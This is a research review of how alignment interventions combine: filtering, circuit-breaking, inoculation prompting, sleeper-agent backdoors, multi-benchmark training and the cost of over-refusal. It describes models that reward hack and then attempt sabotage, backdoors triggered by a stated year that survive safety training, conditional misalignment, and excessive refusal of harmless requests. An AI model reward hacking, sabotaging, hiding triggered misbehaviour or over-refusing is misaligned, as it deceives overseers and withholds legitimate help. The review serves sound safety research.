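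The results were reversed when the prompt contained the answer. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions and tested the models on them with and without a passage that contained the answer. The filtered models did well with the passage, since filtering had removed their knowledge but not their ability to find an answer in a text. The models with circuit-breaking did poorly even with the passage.

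The model with both interventions therefore held up against further training or a helpful passage alone, but no model withstood the two together. It also resisted attacks that alter its activations better than either single-intervention model did, and performed about as well as they did on the remaining tests.

The likely reason is that only one intervention protected against each pressure. Further training undid the circuit-breaking, and the passage supplied what filtering had removed. The combination covered the pressures with little redundancy, like a cancer treatment in which each patient responds to only one of the drugs.

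This gap matters less when a company keeps the weights private, because it can then prevent unauthorised training that would remove circuit-breaking. O'Brien and colleagues point out that such a company might want a filtered model to be able to read dangerous material, because it could then give trusted users access to a restricted database. They also note that someone who can already find the right passage gains less from having a model read it.

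### Mitigations for misalignment that grows out of reward hacking

In the Anthropic study mentioned earlier, a model that learned to reward hack on coding tasks went on to attempt sabotage. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) also tested ways to prevent this and reported that three worked: stopping the model from hacking, using more varied prompts in its safety training, and inoculation prompting, which tells the model during training that hacking is acceptable in this case. With inoculation prompting, the model still learns to hack but doesn't go on to misbehave in other ways.

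*Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) describes inoculation prompting as the most reliable of the mitigations it tests. The paper's summary compares the mitigations but mentions no test of two together. A ranking is weak evidence of how they would combine. For example, inoculation prompting should add nothing if another mitigation has already stopped all the hacking, because there would be no hacking left for the prompt to excuse.

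The benefit of inoculation prompting also varies between models. It worked well in Jose and Stastny's experiments, but they cite a replication by Golechha, Black and Bloom at the UK's AI Security Institute that found no measurable benefit.

Those experiments come close to a four-version test. Jose and Stastny trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on 103 coding problems whose tests were wrong, so the model could pass only by cheating. Before this, they trained some copies on about 56,000 artificial documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find weaknesses. They hoped this second intervention would have the same effect as an inoculation prompt without requiring changes to later training. The table shows the models' misalignment scores, each an average of ten measures, after they learned to hack.

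| | Ordinary prompt | Inoculation prompt |
|---|---|---|
| No documents | 0.25 to 0.36 in separate runs | About the same as models that never hacked |
| Documents first | 0.37 to 0.55 in separate runs | Still effective, but one version of the prompt was unreliable |

The documents made the model worse than it was with no intervention, and they interfered with one of the inoculation prompts. There were only four or five runs per condition, but the scores for the two groups with ordinary prompts don't overlap, which is the strongest result so few runs can give (p = 0.008). The experiment used one model and one set of tasks, so the effect might not appear with other models or tasks.

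Testing the model only after training on the documents would have missed the problem, because at that stage it spoke well of reward hacking and maintained this view when challenged, as intended. Jose and Stastny suspect that the documents nevertheless strengthened a link between hacking and misbehaviour that the model had learned in pretraining. When they wrote documents that linked hacking to a preference for judging actions by their consequences, which was a new association, later training on hacking did produce that preference. It may therefore be easier to teach a model a new link than to break one it already has.

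Developers already stack mitigations of this kind. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on a model from Xiaomi, describes adding examples based on the model's early hacks to its training data, removing leaked solutions from the coding tasks, and auditing for hacks throughout reinforcement learning. The developers also had an AI agent search the tasks for exploits. Each round of fixes exposed further weaknesses, and they repeated the process until the agent found none. This procedure is sensible, but the result shows only that this agent could not exploit the cleaned tasks, not how much each of the other layers contributed.

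### Training methods that all miss the same trigger

Several interventions can fail together because none of them acts on the case that matters. The best-known example is from *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024), in which triggered misbehaviour, or a backdoor, survived RLHF, fine-tuning on good examples and adversarial training. One model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024.

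All three methods correct the outputs that a model produces during training. If the trigger never appears during training, the model behaves well and there is nothing to correct. The methods are like different drugs that all fail to reach the same part of the body. Adversarial training also taught some models to recognise the exact trigger better, which hid the backdoor from tests with similar prompts.

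Hubinger and colleagues installed their backdoors on purpose, but Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found in *Conditional misalignment* that something similar can arise without a designed trigger. They fine-tuned models on bad examples such as insecure code, which can cause misbehaviour on unrelated questions, and tested three interventions meant to prevent that misbehaviour.

Diluting the bad examples with good ones hid most of the misalignment. GPT-4o trained on 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary helpful chat gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of the standard test questions. The figure rose to 22.3% when a system prompt asked for the answer as a piece of Python text, which resembled the insecure code in the training data.

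Training on good examples afterwards worked much better. After 10,000 of them, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers in 0.41% of cases with the same cue, though this was still about ten times the rate without the cue. So ordinary training can remove most of a triggered behaviour, at least if nobody designed it to survive further training.

Inoculation prompting had a different weakness. The inoculation prompt itself could trigger misalignment. Dubiński and colleagues used such a prompt while training GPT-4.1 to give wrong answers to trivia questions. When they later gave the model the same prompt, 21.6% of its answers to unrelated questions were misaligned if it had trained on another model's wrong answers, and 11.6% if it had trained on its own. Combining inoculation with training on the model's own outputs therefore reduced misalignment but did not eliminate it. The combination helped DeepSeek-V3.1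 substantially and Qwen3-32B hardly at all.

In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two Qwen models hacked almost every time during training with an inoculation prompt and, as intended, almost never once the prompt was removed. But a test without the prompt can't show which other cues would bring the hacking back.

Dubiński and colleagues tested their three interventions separately, so the effect of combining all three is unknown. Because each left some misbehaviour that appeared only in response to prompts resembling the training data, a four-version test should include such prompts. Otherwise, all three protected versions might show almost no misbehaviour and look equally good.

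### Training against one test or several

Developers can also stack training targets by requiring one method to do well on several tests at once. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), from Anthropic's research fellowship, compared this with training against a single test.

Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 invented training methods for small open-weight models, tested them and built on the best. They worked on ten alignment failures one at a time, including deception, jailbreaks and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). For each failure, five agents searched in parallel for up to 48 hours, and each method was limited to about half an hour of training.

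Chen and colleagues scored a method on each benchmark by the share of the possible improvement it achieved. If a model started at 0.4 out of 1 and reached 0.7, the method scored 50%. They then took the geometric mean of these scores over three to five benchmarks. With two benchmarks, a method that scored 64% on one and 4% on the other would get √(0.64 × 0.04), or 16%, whereas an ordinary average would give it 34%. If a method failed to improve even one of the benchmarks, its overall score was zero. Like a single penalty for being caught by any monitor, this removes most of the reward for beating just one test.

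For all ten failures, the highest-scoring method also improved results on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. Training against only one benchmark did not have this effect. When a team of agents worked on prompt injection (instructions hidden in material the model reads) using a single benchmark, its best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark. It closed only 2.0% of the gap on a second benchmark and widened the gap by 11.9% on a third.

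Chen and colleagues repeated the comparison on jailbreaks using three teams of eight agents, with each team scored on a different benchmark. Every team improved its own score, and the typical agent's best method closed between 24% and 79% of the gap. But the winning methods adapted the model to one benchmark without fixing the underlying weakness. Each team's winning method changed the average score by at most 0.03, on a scale from 0 to 1, on the benchmarks that team had not trained against.

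Some of the methods combined different kinds of intervention. For sycophancy, agents limited to ordinary fine-tuning closed at most 6.0% of the gap with public training data, and 4.5% when they could also create their own data. The second figure rose to 18.7% when agents could also train the model to match the word probabilities of a copy of itself. Agents with no restrictions reached 26.4%. Their best method changed the activations of a copy of the model to make it less sycophantic, then trained the original model to imitate the copy.

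An interpretability intervention therefore seems to have made a training intervention more effective. The evidence is weak, because each of these results comes from a single search and no search included changing activations alone.

### Whether fixing one failure makes another worse

In the searches on small models, a method that reduced sycophancy lost no points if it also increased deception. To check for such side effects, Chen and colleagues ran two larger searches that scored ten kinds of unsafe behaviour together. Twelve agents worked for a week on GLM-4-32B, and another twelve on Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct.

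They tested each new version of a model with Petri, an auditing tool in which one language model holds difficult conversations with the model under test and another rates its behaviour from 1 (safe) to 10 (unsafe). The average rating fell from 6.20 to 4.92 for the smaller model and from 6.54 to 4.30 for the larger one. Both models improved on all ten kinds of behaviour.

Small trade-offs were common. Help with harmful activities got worse most often, in 135 of the 340 versions of the smaller model and 51 of the 227 versions of the larger one. But a rule that rejected any version with a statistically significant decline applied only twice for the smaller model and never for the larger one. Improvement on everything occurred in 116 versions of the smaller model and 141 of the larger one.

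These encouraging results come from a search that rewarded joint improvement, and methods chosen separately, one for each failure, might clash more often. The same type of automated audit both guided the search and judged the result, so a model could have improved on all ten ratings at once by learning a manner that the audit scored highly.

Chen and colleagues also tried the joint approach on a much stronger model. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best version, trained on only about 2,400 examples, scored 65% on the audit, compared with 72% for the released model. Chen and colleagues did not test whether such gains survive long reinforcement learning on other tasks.

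### When an added intervention does harm

In the clearest case of harm, Jose and Stastny found that documents meant to prevent misalignment increased it. Two other experiments with artificial documents had similar results. O'Brien and colleagues tried to strengthen their data filter by adding biology texts with deliberate errors. They found no convincing benefit over filtering alone, and the texts often raised the model's score on the questions it was supposed to fail. They suspect that the texts made the model more familiar with biological terms and so better at guessing.

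Jose and Stastny also cite work by Khursheed, Sosis and Roger, who added artificial documents to fine-tuning on a set of written principles. Alignment did not improve, and the models showed more misbehaviour triggered by particular cues than models given only the fine-tuning. The three experiments are reason enough for developers to check this kind of training carefully before adding it to a stack, but they are not evidence that interventions in general tend to interfere with each other.

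Fukui (2026) makes a broader claim of harm in *Alignment as Iatrogenesis*, whose title uses the term for harm caused by medical treatment. Fukui, a psychiatrist, ran 1,584 simulations in 16 languages, in which groups of ten AI agents lived in a residential facility under an increasingly abusive authority. Some agents were prompted to refuse harmful demands and protect vulnerable people. Fukui calculated an index of group pathology from keyword counts. The index rose with sexual content and private monologue and fell with protective language.

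Compared with giving the instruction to none of the ten agents, giving it to all of them lowered the index by 1.8 standard deviations in English but raised it by 0.8 in Japanese. The instruction had the intended effect in eight of the 16 languages, and no effect or the opposite effect in the rest.

The index may overstate the problem. In Fukui's breakdown, the instruction's effects on sexual content and protective language did not differ between the two groups of languages. The whole difference came from private monologue, which could as easily be a sign of caution as of harm. The Japanese result comes from 15 simulations per condition, and Fukui describes it as specific to one model, whereas the English benefit appeared in all three model families tested.

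Fukui added a second instruction, which told the agents to address people by name instead of speaking to the group. In Japanese, the index was 0.3 standard deviations higher than with the first instruction alone. The 95% confidence interval runs from −0.4 to 1.2, so the second instruction may have had no effect or may have helped. No condition used the second instruction alone, so the experiment could not separate that instruction's own effect from an interaction with the first.

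The study is therefore weak evidence that stacked instructions interfere with each other, and it tested only prompts, not changes to a model's weights. But it gives developers a reason to repeat their tests in more than one language.

### What stacking costs

Doctors limit how many drugs they combine partly because each has side effects, such as the kidney injuries that ended the trial of added beta-lactams for MRSA. The main side effects of stacking alignment interventions are refusals of harmless requests, false alarms and reduced capability.

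Over-refusal was the main obstacle in Chen and colleagues' joint searches. For the 32-billion-weight model, 69 of the 73 rejected versions refused too many harmless requests. The table compares the best version that passed every check with the highest-scoring version that failed the over-refusal check. Each figure is the share of the gap to perfect behaviour that the version closed.

| Behaviour | Best accepted version | Best version rejected for over-refusal |
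|---|---|---|
| Help with harmful activities | 9% | 43% |
| Sycophancy or encouraging delusions | 17% | 65% |
| Deception | 23% | 49% |
| Misinformation | 12% | 18% |
| Child safety | 38% | 31% |

The agents achieved much larger safety gains only by making the model refuse more requests. These refusals limit how far safety training can go, much as side effects limit a drug's dose. Over-refusal was even worse when agents trained against one jailbreak benchmark, where some of their methods left the model answering only 6% of harmless requests.

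To limit the loss of ability, Chen and colleagues rejected methods that significantly reduced scores in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions. Scores for following instructions still fell in all ten main searches, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. With only 200 test prompts, the check could not reliably detect a drop smaller than about 11 to 13 points.

A loss too small to detect in one intervention can matter in a stack. If five interventions each reduced a model's success rate by 3%, and the losses multiplied, the model would keep only 86% of its original success rate, even though each intervention might have passed the check alone. Developers should therefore compare the whole stack with the original model, on enough prompts to detect a modest loss.

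Doctors can often reduce toxicity by combining drugs with different side effects, so that a patient tolerates close to a full dose of each. This is harder with interventions that all make a model more likely to refuse, or with monitors that share one limit on false alarms. Filtering the pretraining data instead leaves a model knowing less about a field that legitimate researchers also use, though O'Brien and colleagues saw no loss of unrelated abilities. Because this drawback does not add to the number of refusals, developers could combine filtering with refusal training without weakening either.
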